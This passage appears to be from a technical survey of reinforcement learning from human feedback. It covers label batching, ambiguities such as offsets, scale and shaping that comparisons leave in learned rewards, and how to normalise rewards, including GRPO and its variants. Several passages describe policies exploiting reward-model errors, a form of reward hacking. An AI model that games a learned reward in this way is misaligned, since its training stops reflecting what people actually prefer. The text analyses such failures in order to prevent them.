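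AERO divides the prompts in a batch by how much the reward models disagree about each one relative to the others, not by a fixed standard of certainty. Late in training, when the models may agree about nearly everything, it still sends the most disputed prompts to the labeller. Early on, when the models have learned little, it still relies on them for the least disputed ones. Agreement can also be misleading. If every reward model has learned to score longer responses higher, the models will agree, and nobody will ask a person whether the longer response is better. A developer could guard against this by also sending people a small random sample of the undisputed prompts.

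### What waiting for answers costs

Methods that update after every few answers assume that the answers arrive quickly, as they do from a simulated labeller. People take longer. In the study where annotators compared long responses, each choice took about seven minutes. At that speed, collecting 20,000 labels in batches of 64 would take 313 batches and about 36 hours of waiting, even with 64 people answering at once. With eight people it would take about 12 days. The processors that train the policy would be idle for much of this time unless the developer had other work for them.

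In the 2017 method, the policy kept training without pausing for labels. But if the labellers stop for the night, the policy keeps optimising a fixed reward and may over-optimise it. The developer has to leave machines idle, use outdated labels, or find a way to ask many questions at once without losing much.

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues proved that asking in large batches can lose very little. The batch version of their algorithm uses lazy updates, which means that it collects pairs of trajectories and postpones the questions until their labels would add enough information. It measures this by the determinant of the information matrix, which D-optimal design also tries to increase. The algorithm sends a new batch to the labellers when the determinant has grown by a factor of 1 + C, where C is a constant the developer chooses.

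In the earlier example, nine past pairs differ in speed and one differs in energy use, giving a determinant of 9. If C is 1, the program waits until the determinant has doubled to 18, which would take one new energy pair or nine new speed pairs. The program can calculate when to ask without any feedback in the meantime, because this version of the matrix depends only on the features of the trajectories.

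Information becomes harder to add as it accumulates, so the batches grow. Over T rounds, the number of batches is at most

(d / ln(1 + C)) × ln(1 + T × S² / (λ × d))

where d is the number of features, S is an upper limit on the size of a trajectory's total features and λ is a constant that keeps the early estimates stable. With d = 10, C = 1 and S²/λ = 1, there are at most 100 batches in 10,000 rounds and 133 in 100,000. A project ten times as long would need people to be available only a third more often.

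Lazy updates weaken the theoretical guarantee only slightly. When the labeller is asked after every round, the total reward lost by using imperfect policies grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, T, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. Lazy updates multiply the upper limit on the total loss by √(1 + C), which is 1.41 when C is 1. A larger C means the labeller is interrupted less often, but it raises the limit on the loss.

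Lazy updates make the program wait less often, but they don't necessarily reduce the number of answers it needs. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues cite a proof that, in the worst case, the number of answers needed by any method with a loss this small grows in proportion to T. They needed fewer labels on a simulated pole-balancing task because they picked the most informative pairs within each batch. Their guarantee also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, an assumption that a large neural network doesn't meet while its internal features are changing.

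### When do more labels stop helping?

On simulated robots, the performance of an agent trained with the true reward is an approximate upper limit. Christiano and colleagues came close to that limit with 700 labels, so further labels could add little. The benefit of extra labels can fall sharply much sooner, as it did after 20 labels on Yang and colleagues' hammering task.

Gains also shrink in open-ended writing, which has no obvious ceiling, as in the slowdown that Wolf and colleagues saw after three rounds. Asghari and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hou and colleagues in which substantially more preference data brought only insignificant improvements. Asghari and colleagues expect labels gathered online to keep their value for longer, and project that a million of them would match a billion gathered offline. Their offline experiments used only 200,000 labels, so the projection extends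 5,000 times beyond the data and is a poor guide to how many labels a developer should plan for.

A developer who collects labels in rounds can check whether more are needed by testing the current reward model on a small fresh batch before retraining it. If it predicts the new labels as well as it predicted held-out labels from the previous round, the policy probably hasn't moved far beyond the responses that the reward model can score accurately, and the next large batch can wait. If accuracy falls, the policy may be producing responses that the reward model scores wrongly, or responses so similar in quality that people can hardly choose between them. Asking two people about each pair helps to distinguish these cases, because they will still agree if only the reward model is wrong.

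## What do comparisons leave undetermined in the learned reward?

Even unlimited comparisons can leave parts of the reward function undetermined. If two reward functions predict the same answer to every query, they have the same loss, so the labels can't determine which one is learned. That then depends on things unrelated to people's preferences, such as the network's starting weights. The difference is often harmless, but in some tasks it can reverse what the agent learns to do.

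### Adding a constant to every step

Suppose clips A and B both last L steps, and a constant c, the offset, is added to the reward for every step. Both totals rise by L × c, so the difference between them stays the same:

(R(A) + L × c) − (R(B) + L × c) = R(A) − R(B)

The Bradley–Terry model uses only this difference, so no comparison of equal-length clips can reveal the offset.

The offset matters when the agent can affect how long the task lasts. Suppose an agent receives a reward of −0.1 for every step until it reaches a goal. Finishing in 10 steps gives a total of −1 and wandering for 100 steps gives −10, so the best policy goes straight to the goal. Adding 0.2 to every step's reward makes it 0.1. The totals become 1 and 10, so the best policy now avoids the goal. If every attempt lasted exactly 100 steps, the offset would add 20 to every total and the best policy would stay the same.

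In the delivery game that Knox and colleagues studied, this problem led the summed-reward model to a policy much worse than random moves. They removed only the pairs of clips in which a van's task ended before the clip did. Fitted to the remaining human answers, the summed-reward model produced a policy that scored −12.7, on a scale where random moves score 0 and the best policy scores 1. The regret model, fitted to the same answers, produced a policy that scored 0.999.

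The missing pairs had determined the offset because Knox and colleagues counted the time after the task ended as extra steps worth zero. If a van arrives on the first step of a three-step clip, an offset of c adds c to that clip's total but 3c to the total of a clip in which the van keeps driving. The difference between the totals changes by 2c, so the labels can provide evidence against a wrong offset. This assumes that people also value the time after the task at zero, but they may value it more highly if the van could start another delivery.

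An offset also distorts comparisons between clips of different lengths. Suppose two clips show equally good walking, one for 50 steps and the other for 25, and the true reward is zero throughout. An offset of 0.1 adds 5 to the longer clip's total reward and 2.5 to the shorter one's, which raises the predicted chance of preferring the longer clip from 50% to 92%. An offset of −0.1 lowers that chance from 50% to 8%.

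Training on clips of unequal length would determine the offset, but might set it to the wrong value. A person who judges average quality would call a short clip and a long clip of equally good walking a tie. The reward model could match that judgment only by giving good walking a reward of about zero per step, even if walking deserved more.

### Why the 2017 experiments hid the ends of episodes

Christiano and colleagues removed variable-length episodes, but for a different reason. In the standard robot tasks, an episode (one attempt) ends when the robot falls over. They found that these endings reveal information about the task even when the agent can't see the reward. For example, if every step earns a small positive reward, the robot earns more by staying upright, so it could learn to balance without any labels about falling, whereas if every step earns a negative reward, it could learn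 to fall immediately.

Christiano and colleagues wanted human feedback to be the agent's only guidance. In the robot tasks, they let episodes continue after a fall and replaced the ending with a penalty that the agent had to learn from the labels. The Atari games still restarted, but the agent received no signal that it had lost a life or that a game had ended, so it experienced one continuous episode.

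These changes also made the offset harmless, because the agent could no longer lengthen or shorten an episode. Knox and colleagues suggest that the offset problem may partly explain why researchers often force tasks to a fixed length, although they knew of no earlier paper that gave this reason. Fixed lengths are less suitable for a robot that should stop when its job is done.

### A separate constant for every prompt

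A language model's reward can have a different offset for every prompt. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) writes the equivalent reward functions as

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + C(x)

where C(x) can be any number that depends only on the prompt x. C(x) cancels in each comparison, just as the term with Z(x) does in DPO. A reward model could score all responses to one prompt near 0 and all responses to another near 50 without any effect on its loss.

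Ordinary RLHF is unaffected, because a policy can't choose its prompts. In the earlier two-response example, rewards of 52 and 51 would lead to the same probabilities as rewards of 2 and 1, because the extra factor of e⁵⁰ appears in both products and in their sum, and so cancels. Response length doesn't matter either if the reward model gives one score to the whole text, since long and short responses then each receive the constant once. If a developer rewarded every token separately, a positive constant would favour long responses.

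The constants do matter when a developer compares scores across prompts or combines several reward models.

### When labels determine the scale

Christiano and colleagues call the reward's scale "arbitrary" because the reward model is used only to compare two totals. Doubling every reward doesn't change which total is larger or which policy earns the most, but it does change the Bradley–Terry model's predictions. If two totals differ by 1, for example, doubling them raises the predicted chance that the option with the larger total is preferred from 73% to 88%.

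When people disagree, their labels therefore contain information about the scale. If 90 out of 100 people prefer A, the best-fitting gap is ln(90/10), or 2.20. The gap also depends on how often labellers are assumed to answer at random. If the rate is 10%, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, the same majority implies a gap of 2.83.

The scale of the learned reward depends on how consistent people are as well as how much better one clip is. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes models that multiply the reward gap by a separate consistency factor, k, for each labeller. Only the product of k and the gap can be estimated from one person's labels. Suppose two people both value clip A at 1 more than clip B, but one is careful (k = 2) and the other careless (k = 0.5). The careful person chooses A 88% of the time and the careless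 one 62%. Separate reward models would learn gaps of 2 and 0.5, and a single model trained on equal numbers of labels from both would learn a gap of 1.1.

If the labels never conflict, they don't determine the scale at all. The table shows the average loss per label for a single pair of clips.

| Reward gap | Loss if all 100 people prefer A | Loss if 90 prefer A and 10 prefer B |
| --- | --- | --- |
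| 1 | 0.313 | 0.413 |
| 2.20 | 0.105 | 0.325 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.507 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 1.000 |

With ten dissenting labels, the loss is lowest at a gap of 2.20. With none, a larger gap always lowers the loss, so the fitted gap can grow without limit. The same can happen across a whole dataset if the reward model ranks every pair as labelled, since doubling all its scores lowers the loss on every pair. A model may manage this even when people would disagree about a pair, because the dataset may contain only one answer to each query and a large network may fit them all. Allowing for misclicks flattens the loss at large gaps, but the fitted gap can still grow without limit.

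Regularisation, which penalises large weights in the network, stops the gap from growing without limit. In a simplified example, adding a penalty of 0.05 × gap² to the loss for the unanimous pair makes the loss lowest at a gap of 1.63. With a penalty of 0.005 × gap², the loss is lowest at 3.36. The labels are the same in both cases, so the difference in scale comes entirely from the penalty. Christiano and colleagues adjusted their regularisation strength to keep the loss on held-out labels between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss.

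The scale affects the policy when training weighs the reward against something else, such as the KL penalty. Doubling the reward has the same effect as halving β, which in the two-response example raises the better response's probability from 40% to 65%. A developer who switches to more consistent labellers may therefore get a policy that moves further from the reference policy, even with β unchanged.

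### Combining several reward models

Reward models trained on different samples of the same labels can end up with different scales, and averaging their raw scores gives the model with the largest scale the most influence. Suppose two reward models each score A higher than B by 1, and a third scores B higher by 6 because its scale is ten times as large. The raw average favours B by 1.33. On a common scale, the third model favours B by 0.6, and the average favours A by 0.47. Christiano and colleagues therefore normalised each reward model separately before averaging.

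Adding a different constant to each reward model's scores doesn't affect which response has the higher average, but it can make a minimum or median meaningless, as *Helping or Herding?* points out. A cautious developer might use the lowest score that any reward model gives a response. Suppose one model gives responses A and B scores of 2 and 1, and another gives them 11 and 12. The lowest scores are 2 for A and 1 for B, so the second model has no influence. If we subtract 10 from the second model's scores, they become 1 and 2, and the lowest scores tie at 1.

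The remedy in *Helping or Herding?* is to add a small penalty to the loss for each labelled pair:

penalty = η × (r(x, preferred) + r(x, rejected))²

Scores of 12 and 11 have the same Bradley–Terry loss as scores of 0.5 and −0.5, but the penalty is lower for the second pair because it sums to zero rather than 23. The coefficient η has to be small because a prompt may have one pair of good responses and one pair of bad ones, which shouldn't both centre on zero. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses the same penalty in an ensemble, where arbitrary offsets can otherwise make scores drift apart.

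### What unlimited comparisons can establish

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) shows which reward functions comparisons can distinguish. It assumes unlimited labels from people who choose exactly as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, with a known level of consistency.

If people compare clips of every possible length, their choices determine the reward for every possible step exactly, including its offset and scale. This result relies on comparisons with an empty clip, whose total reward is zero. For example, if 73% of people prefer a clip of one step to the empty clip, that step's reward is about 1. Real labellers never see an empty clip, so the result doesn't contradict the ambiguity in rewards learned from equal-length clips.

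If people compare only complete trajectories, their choices leave room for potential shaping, which moves reward between steps. It gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ to

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. The potential is zero in any state where the task ends. With complete trajectories, it must also be the same in every starting state.

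Suppose a robot earns 1 for reaching a goal and nothing on the way. If we give the halfway point a potential of 0.5 and every other state a potential of 0, with γ = 1, the robot instead earns 0.5 for reaching halfway and 0.5 for going on to the goal. The total is still 1, so we can't detect the change by comparing complete trajectories, only by comparing single steps, since the second half of the journey used to earn more than the first and now earns the same.

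Potential shaping never changes the best policy. In a discounted task that never ends, adding a constant to the reward at every step is a form of potential shaping, so it leaves the best policy unchanged. When a task can end, the potential must be zero in the final state, so adding a constant at every step is no longer potential shaping.

Perfectly consistent labels can reveal less about the reward than noisy ones, as the earlier gamble showed. In some environments, they can't rule out distortions that preserve the order of the rewards and keep zero at zero, such as changing the gamble's prize from 9 to 11. Skalse and colleagues also showed that choices between gambles, rather than single outcomes, would remove this ambiguity and leave only shaping, scale and the rewards of unreachable steps undetermined.

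| Change to the reward | Can comparisons reveal it? | Can it change the best policy? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same constant on every step | Not with equal-length clips | Yes, if the agent can affect the task's length |
| A constant for each prompt | Not with responses to the same prompt | No, for single responses |
| A different positive scale | Yes, if labels conflict and the labellers' consistency is known | Only if training also includes a KL penalty or similar term |
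| Potential shaping | Not with complete trajectories | No |
| An order-preserving distortion | Not always with perfectly consistent labels | Yes, if outcomes are random |

Under these assumptions, noisy comparisons are therefore enough to find the best policy within one environment. But they contain no information about steps that can't occur in that environment. If a simulator never includes a wet floor, the reward model can give slipping any score, and a robot that uses it in a real kitchen may learn the wrong behaviour. Skalse and colleagues also warn that the information comparisons give about the reward's scale depends heavily on the exact form of people's mistakes, and that real datasets are finite.

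### Learning from regret instead

In *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) propose a way to learn preferences without choosing an offset. They treat a response as a series of reasoning steps and assume that the best policy maximises reward minus a KL penalty. Many reward functions then share the same best policy, differing by an arbitrary function b(s) of the text so far, which is a form of potential shaping.

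Kim and colleagues argue that b(s) can still affect learning from limited data. They say large values make the policy stay close to familiar behaviour and small ones may encourage unfamiliar behaviour. Developers can fix b(s) by normalising the reward or by giving the answer "I don't know" a reward of zero, but neither convention comes from the labels.

Their method, RePO, assumes that people judge a step by its regret, the gap between the best achievable value and the value of the step taken:

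best value = b(s)

value of the step = β ln(π_best / π_ref) + b(s) − β × D

regret = −β ln(π_best / π_ref) + β × D

D measures how far the policy that wrote the text is likely to depart from the best policy in later steps. Suppose β is 1, the log ratio is −0.30 and D is 0.2. The two values are 0 and −0.5 if b(s) is 0, and 50 and 49.5 if b(s) is 50, so the regret is 0.5 either way. RePO replaces π_best with the policy being trained and fits that policy to the labels with the logistic formula, as DPO does.

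Labels based on regret stay the same only under reward shifts that leave the best policy unchanged. In the earlier task, wandering is a mistake if the reward for each step is −0.1, and finishing is a mistake if it is +0.1. The labels would therefore differ between these two rewards, which is why the regret model succeeded in the delivery game.

RePO requires the probability that the original policy would write each step. When these probabilities are unknown, a simpler version assumes that policy could have written only the recorded text. Both versions estimate D from the single recorded continuation, since generating many would take a lot of computation.

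After adjustment for answer length, a model with four billion parameters won 55.1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 when trained with RePO and 32.9% when trained with DPO. AlpacaEval 2 uses an AI model to judge open-ended answers. Another direct method, KTO, which learns from responses individually marked as good or bad, scored 63.9% on the Arena-Hard test, compared with 60.1% for RePO. RePO also did better than DPO on most mathematics tests, but for those tests Kim and colleagues tuned the settings only for RePO and gave it a learning rate ten times as high as DPO's.

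When DPO compares complete responses to the same prompt, b(s) already cancels, so ignoring it probably doesn't explain these gains. RePO therefore differs from DPO mainly in its term for later departures from the best policy. The labels came from GPT-5-mini or from checks of final answers, so the experiments didn't test whether people judge text by regret.

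## How should the learned reward be rescaled before training the policy on it?

Comparisons leave the reward's offset free and fix its scale only loosely, but a training algorithm needs definite numbers. Many developers therefore replace each learned reward r with

r′ = (r − m) / s

where m is an average and s is a standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread around m. The main question is which rewards to calculate m and s from: all recent behaviour, a fixed set of examples, one training batch, or only the responses to one prompt. Some of these choices merely make training steadier, while others change what the policy learns to do.

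### Scale and the KL penalty

Doubling the reward has the same effect as halving β because, when a developer multiplies every reward by c, the policy maximises

c × average reward − β × KL = c × [average reward − (β/c) × KL]

The c in front of the bracket doesn't affect which policy is best, so multiplying the reward by c has the same effect as dividing β by c. The table extends the earlier two-response example, with rewards of 2 and 1, a reference policy that picks the better response 20% of the time, and a β of 1.

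| Multiplier c | Equivalent β | Better response chosen | KL divergence from the reference policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2 | 29% | 0.02 |
| 1 | 1 | 40% | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 65% | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 97% | 1.45 |

Dividing the rewards by a standard deviation of 4 has the same effect as keeping the original rewards and quadrupling β, so the policy moves less. A β copied from another project is therefore of little use unless both projects scale their rewards alike. For example, in *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning*, Faye, Azzag and Lebbah (2025) standardise response scores from 0 to 10 to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before training, so their β applies to standard deviations, not to points on the original scale.

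It also matters whether the KL penalty comes before or after the rescaling. *REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method for language models whose basic version subtracts the penalty from the reward and then standardises the result. Standardising divides the reward and the penalty by the same number, so it doesn't change the balance between them, and a reward model with twice the scale would still halve the effective β.

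### Zero mean and a fixed spread

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues rescaled the learned reward to a mean of zero, with a standard deviation of 1 on the robot tasks and 0.05 on Atari. They chose 0.05 so that they could keep the learning rate and the bonus for unpredictable actions that already worked with the games' true rewards, though they could have changed those settings instead. A small value makes sense for games where most steps earn nothing. If one step in 400 earns 1 and the rest earn 0, the standard deviation is about 0.05.

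Subtracting the mean was safe with these fixed-length episodes. In the earlier task where the agent gets a reward of −0.1 for each step until it reaches a goal, subtracting the mean would make every step's reward 0, so the agent would gain nothing by finishing sooner.

Because the reward model keeps changing during training, m and s soon go out of date. After a refit, every score might be twice as large, which would halve the effective β. Recalculating s removes that jump. But statistics from recent behaviour also change as the policy improves. Suppose rewards average 2 early in training, with a standard deviation of 4, and later average 8, with a standard deviation of 1. Behaviour with a reward of 6 has a normalised reward of 1 at first and −2 later, and a one-point gap counts four times as much. The training signal stays strong, but it depends more and more on small differences that the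 reward model may get wrong. The normalised average also stays at zero, so the developer has to track progress in some other way.

Normalising doesn't remove every effect of a changing reward. On the robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues also had to adjust the bonus for unpredictable actions, because otherwise their algorithm could explore too little when the reward changed. An agent that learns from stored behaviour, as PEBBLE's does, also needs all its stored rewards to be on the current scale.

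Developers of language models often calculate m and s once, on a fixed set of examples such as the preference data. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (Yin, Yang et al., 2025) describes this as the practice in most open-source RLHF code based on PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. With m and s fixed, a rising average does show progress on the learned reward, but the developer has to recalculate m and s after refitting the reward model.

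OpenAI used a simpler rule for its 2020 summarisation models, which Stiennon and colleagues described, and again for InstructGPT. It subtracted one constant so that human-written reference answers had an average score of zero:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − average score of the reference answers

A positive score then means that a response beats the average reference answer. Like the other constants in a language model's reward, this one doesn't change which policy is best.

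PEBBLE ends its reward network with the function tanh, which turns any number into one between −1 and 1, so the reward for each step stays in that range. This keeps the fitted difference in reward between two clips from growing without limit when all the labels agree. Two one-step clips can differ by at most 2, which caps the predicted chance of preferring one of them at 88%. With 50-step clips, the totals can differ by up to 100, so the cap hardly affects the fit.

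Applying tanh after fitting the reward model is riskier, because it can reverse the ranking of two clips. Suppose one clip has two steps worth 1 each and another has steps worth 3 and 0. The totals are 2 and 3, so the second clip ranks higher. After tanh, the totals are 1.52 and 0.995, so the first does. When tanh is part of the network from the start, training on the preference labels can correct such errors.

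### Standardising over a batch or over one prompt

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for mathematical reasoning, samples several responses to each prompt and compares them with one another:

advantage = (r − average for this prompt) / (standard deviation for this prompt)

The advantage determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of a response. Subtracting the prompt's average removes the arbitrary constant that a reward model can add for each prompt. It also means the developer doesn't have to train another network to predict that average. Few people object to the subtraction, but several research groups have criticised the division.

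One version of REINFORCE++ keeps the subtraction but divides by the standard deviation over the whole batch, which typically holds 1,000 responses or more. The table compares the two methods on a batch of two prompts with two responses each.

| Scores | After subtracting the prompt's average | GRPO | Dividing by the batch's deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 and 0.52 | −0.01 and 0.01 | −1 and 1 | −0.03 and 0.03 |
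| 0 and 1 | −0.5 and 0.5 | −1 and 1 | −1.41 and 1.41 |

GRPO treats a gap of 0.02 between two responses' rewards the same as a gap of 1. With a learned reward, a gap that small may be an error. If each score includes a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05, a reward model will misrank two responses whose true rewards are 0.50 and 0.52 39% of the time. GRPO would then push the policy towards the worse response as strongly as if the gap were large.

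The division also weakens the KL penalty on such prompts. In GRPO the penalty is a separate term, so dividing the rewards by s has the same effect as multiplying β by s for that prompt. The effective β is therefore 50 times smaller for the close pair than for the clear pair.

Hu and colleagues' formula for GRPO adds a constant, ε, to the standard deviation to prevent division by zero. A larger constant would reduce the problem. With an ε of 0.1, the advantages would be ±0.09 for the close pair and ±0.83 for the clear one.

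### The dispute over dividing by the prompt's deviation

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, call the effect a question-level difficulty bias. They studied training in which a program marks each answer right (1) or wrong (0). The standard deviation is small when almost all the answers to a question are right or almost all are wrong, so dividing by it gives very easy and very hard questions extra weight. Their alternative, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), uses only r minus the prompt's average. It also stops dividing by response length, which had made the penalty per token smaller for long wrong answers. Dr. GRPO matched GRPO's reasoning performance with fewer tokens, but because it makes both changes, we can't tell from that result how much removing the standard deviation contributed.

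Hu and colleagues object that the standard deviation is computed from the same few rewards it divides, which biases the estimated advantage. They also warn that the advantage can "explode" when the responses get similar scores. That warning is overstated, because a standardised value in a group of G responses can never exceed √(G − 1), or 2.65 for eight responses. The danger is instead that tiny gaps in reward get the same weight as large ones.

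Removing the division by the standard deviation does not remove every bias. Training only on prompts with both right and wrong answers introduces another, and *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that the division rescales this bias without eliminating it. For a question the policy solves 5% of the time, the average success rate in mixed groups of eight answers is about 15%, so a correct answer looks less exceptional than it is, with or without the division.

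The most detailed defence of the division comes from Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. If k of G answers are right, the standard deviation is

s = √(k(G − k)) / G

They prove that the size of the update is proportional to s with GRPO and to s² with Dr. GRPO. With one right answer out of eight, s is 0.33, and with four it is 0.5. GRPO's update on the harder question is therefore 66% as large as on the evenly split one, and Dr. GRPO's is 44% as large. Dividing by s reduces the difference in weight between the two questions but doesn't remove it.

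With large groups, Dr. GRPO maximises the average across questions of the success rate p, while GRPO maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p. Both objectives are highest when the policy solves every question, but GRPO gives more weight to progress near 0% and 100%. An extra percentage point counts 2.3 times as much at a success rate of 5% as at 50%. Bay and Yearick argue that this can help the policy learn hard questions. In their simulation of 6,000 questions, GRPO raised the success rate on the hardest quarter to 99%, compared with 88% for Dr. GRPO. But each question had its own single parameter, so progress on one could not interfere with another. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is at most 0.5, so every update is at least doubled and part of its lead may come from faster training in general.

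The extra weight is modest in real training with right-or-wrong rewards. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) tracked 901 questions through five GRPO runs with eight answers per question. Among questions with mixed results, the average multiplier 1/s, where s is the standard deviation of the rewards, was 2.84 for the hardest questions and 2.43 for easy ones, or 17% higher for the hardest. With eight right-or-wrong answers, the multiplier can only range from 2 to 3.02. A learned reward has no such limit, since a standard deviation of 0.01 gives a multiplier of 100. Right-or-wrong rewards are also often identical for all eight answers, and the question then has no effect on training. Learned scores are hardly ever identical, so a question whose answers score almost the same still gets full weight.

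Removing the division improved results in most direct tests. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026), training an eight-billion-parameter model without it raised results by 0.06 on average across tasks. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) found that the division generally lowered final performance on Countdown, a number puzzle. *Part I* (2025), a broad comparison of training techniques, found that removing the division helped when rewards were concentrated, as on easy data, but made little difference when they were spread out.

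Hu and colleagues compared REINFORCE++, which uses batch statistics, with GRPO. After training on only 30 competition questions, GRPO solved 95% of them but none of a new set on the first attempt, while REINFORCE++ solved 71% of the training questions and 2.5% of the new ones. With 16 attempts, success on the new set rose to 40% for REINFORCE++ and 0.4% for GRPO. Training on so few questions is an extreme case, and the gap was much smaller in a tool-use experiment, where REINFORCE++ averaged 24.1% and GRPO 22.6%, and the two methods also used different KL terms. Hu and colleagues report that ScaleRL, a study that used 16,000 hours of processor time, found batch statistics only "slightly superior".

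Only one of these comparisons used a reward model trained on preferences. Hu and colleagues fitted the reward model to about 700,000 pairs and used it to train a policy with eight billion parameters. REINFORCE++ scored 46.7 on a chat benchmark with one response per prompt, and GRPO scored 46.8 with four. GRPO's policy moved away from the reference policy faster, which Hu and colleagues interpret as a sign that it was exploiting the reward model. The faster movement may also mean that GRPO's rescaling weakened the KL penalty.

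In theory, there is therefore a strong case against dividing learned rewards by each prompt's standard deviation, but most of the evidence comes from rewards that only mark answers right or wrong. Subtracting the prompt's average and dividing by the batch's standard deviation is the safer default, because it avoids inflating tiny differences between responses and rarely did worse in tests.

A single wrong score can distort the advantages under either method. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a prompt asks for a brief tip and gets four responses. The reward model gives a good, concise response 8 points and a long, repetitive one 20. The four scores average 9, so GRPO's advantages are −0.15 for the good response and +1.66 for the bad one. Subtracting the average is enough to make the good response's advantage negative,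 although Pan and colleagues blame the standardisation. Dividing by the standard deviation actually limits the outlier, since no advantage can exceed 1.73 in a group of four. They propose estimating how uncertain each score is and shrinking the advantages of the uncertain ones. They tested how well this approach predicts rewards, but not whether it trains a better policy.

### When an accurate reward model teaches slowly

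Scores that are close together cause a different problem if the developer does not spread them out. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies reward variance, the square of the standard deviation of the scores given to a policy's own responses to a prompt. Reward models that rank responses identically are equally accurate, but their reward variance can differ because it depends on how far apart the scores are.

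Suppose a policy is equally likely to give three responses. One reward model scores them 0, 0.5 and 1, and another scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. Both rank the responses perfectly, but the first has 2,500 times the variance. Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to

variance^(−1/3)

so this minimum is about 14 times as long for the second reward model. Low variance slows progress on the true reward as well as on the learned one.

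Multiplying all the second model's scores by 50 would fix this example, because multiplying rewards by c multiplies their variance by c². It would not fix a reward model whose scores differ mainly on responses the policy almost never gives. If gibberish scores −1 and every fluent response scores between 0.98 and 1, the overall spread is large but the policy's likely responses get nearly the same score. Razin and colleagues therefore put all their reward models on a common scale before comparing them.

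The researchers trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using a strong public reward model as the true reward. They also trained five other reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from elsewhere. A sixth ranked every pair correctly but gave responses scores that were close together. The table shows three of these models and the true reward.

| Reward used for training | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses |
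| --- | --- | --- |
| Learned from the policy's own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Learned from other responses | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| Perfect ranking, scores close together | 0.111 | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |

Training on the perfectly accurate model, whose scores were close together, raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on a learned reward worked better than training on the true one. The advantage was temporary, because a policy trained on a learned reward stops improving sooner than one trained on the true reward, and may get worse with further training.

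After one pass, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward, while accuracy had a correlation of −0.40. An average of the two had the highest correlation, 0.94. These figures come from only a few reward models, one of which the researchers built to be accurate but slow, so the negative correlation doesn't show that accuracy is harmful. In another test, with four public reward models, training on the one with the highest variance produced the largest gain in that model's own score, but the true reward did not rise to match because the model's accuracy was poor. Which reward model worked best also depended on the policy.

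These results are a reason to use GRPO's division, which enlarges the gaps between likely responses that a reward model scores closely. This helps if the small gaps reflect real differences in quality, but does harm if they are errors. A developer can check by having people compare pairs of the policy's own responses with close scores. If the reward model agrees with people no more often than chance on these pairs, enlarging the gaps will only amplify noise.

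### Normalising by position in the response

Yin and colleagues train a reward model that scores each short segment of a response, usually a few words long. They fit it to preferences between whole responses by averaging the segment rewards. Policy training sums the rewards instead, so adding a constant to every segment's reward affects how long the responses become.

Yin and colleagues found that ordinary openings, such as greetings, tend to get low rewards because they contain little information. Suppose opening segments average 0.2, later ones average 1.2, and all segments together have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Standardising with the overall mean and standard deviation gives a typical opening a reward of −1.6 and a typical later segment +0.4. The policy learns to drop polite openings, and can also increase its total reward by adding ordinary later segments.

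Their remedy is to let the mean and standard deviation depend on position. For segment t of T, the position is p = t/T, and

mean(p) = a × ln p + b

deviation(p) = c × ln p + d

The parameters a, b, c and d are estimated from 60,000 examples in the preference data. Each segment's reward is then standardised using the mean and standard deviation for its position, so a typical segment gets a reward of about 0 wherever it appears.

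The comparison covered four options on a model with 3.8 billion parameters. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2 both use an AI judge, and the AlpacaEval figures are corrected for length.

| Normalisation | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Arena-Hard win rate | Average length (characters) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 19.6% | 29.9% | 2,446 |
| Statistics of all segments | 17.3% | 31.3% | 2,420 |
| Statistics of final segments | 20.3% | 29.2% | 2,551 |
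| Statistics for each position | 31.1% | 34.0% | 2,257 |

Normalising by position gave the best results and the shortest responses, while the two simpler methods were hardly better than no normalisation. The test covers one model, and a reward model that gives a single score to the whole response doesn't need normalising by position.

### Bounding the reward to limit over-optimisation

Rescaling with a mean and a standard deviation leaves very high scores in place, and a policy may reach them by exploiting the reward model's errors. Some developers therefore use a curve that flattens out. Wang and colleagues proposed one such curve in 2024, and Fu and colleagues proposed another in 2025:

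Wang and colleagues: r′ = ln σ(r − r_ref)

Fu and colleagues: r′ = σ(r − r_ref)

Here r_ref is the score of a reference response to the same prompt, so σ(r − r_ref) is the probability, under the Bradley–Terry model, that a person would prefer the new response to the reference.

| r − r_ref | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ln σ(r − r_ref) | −2.13 | −0.69 | −0.13 | −0.02 |
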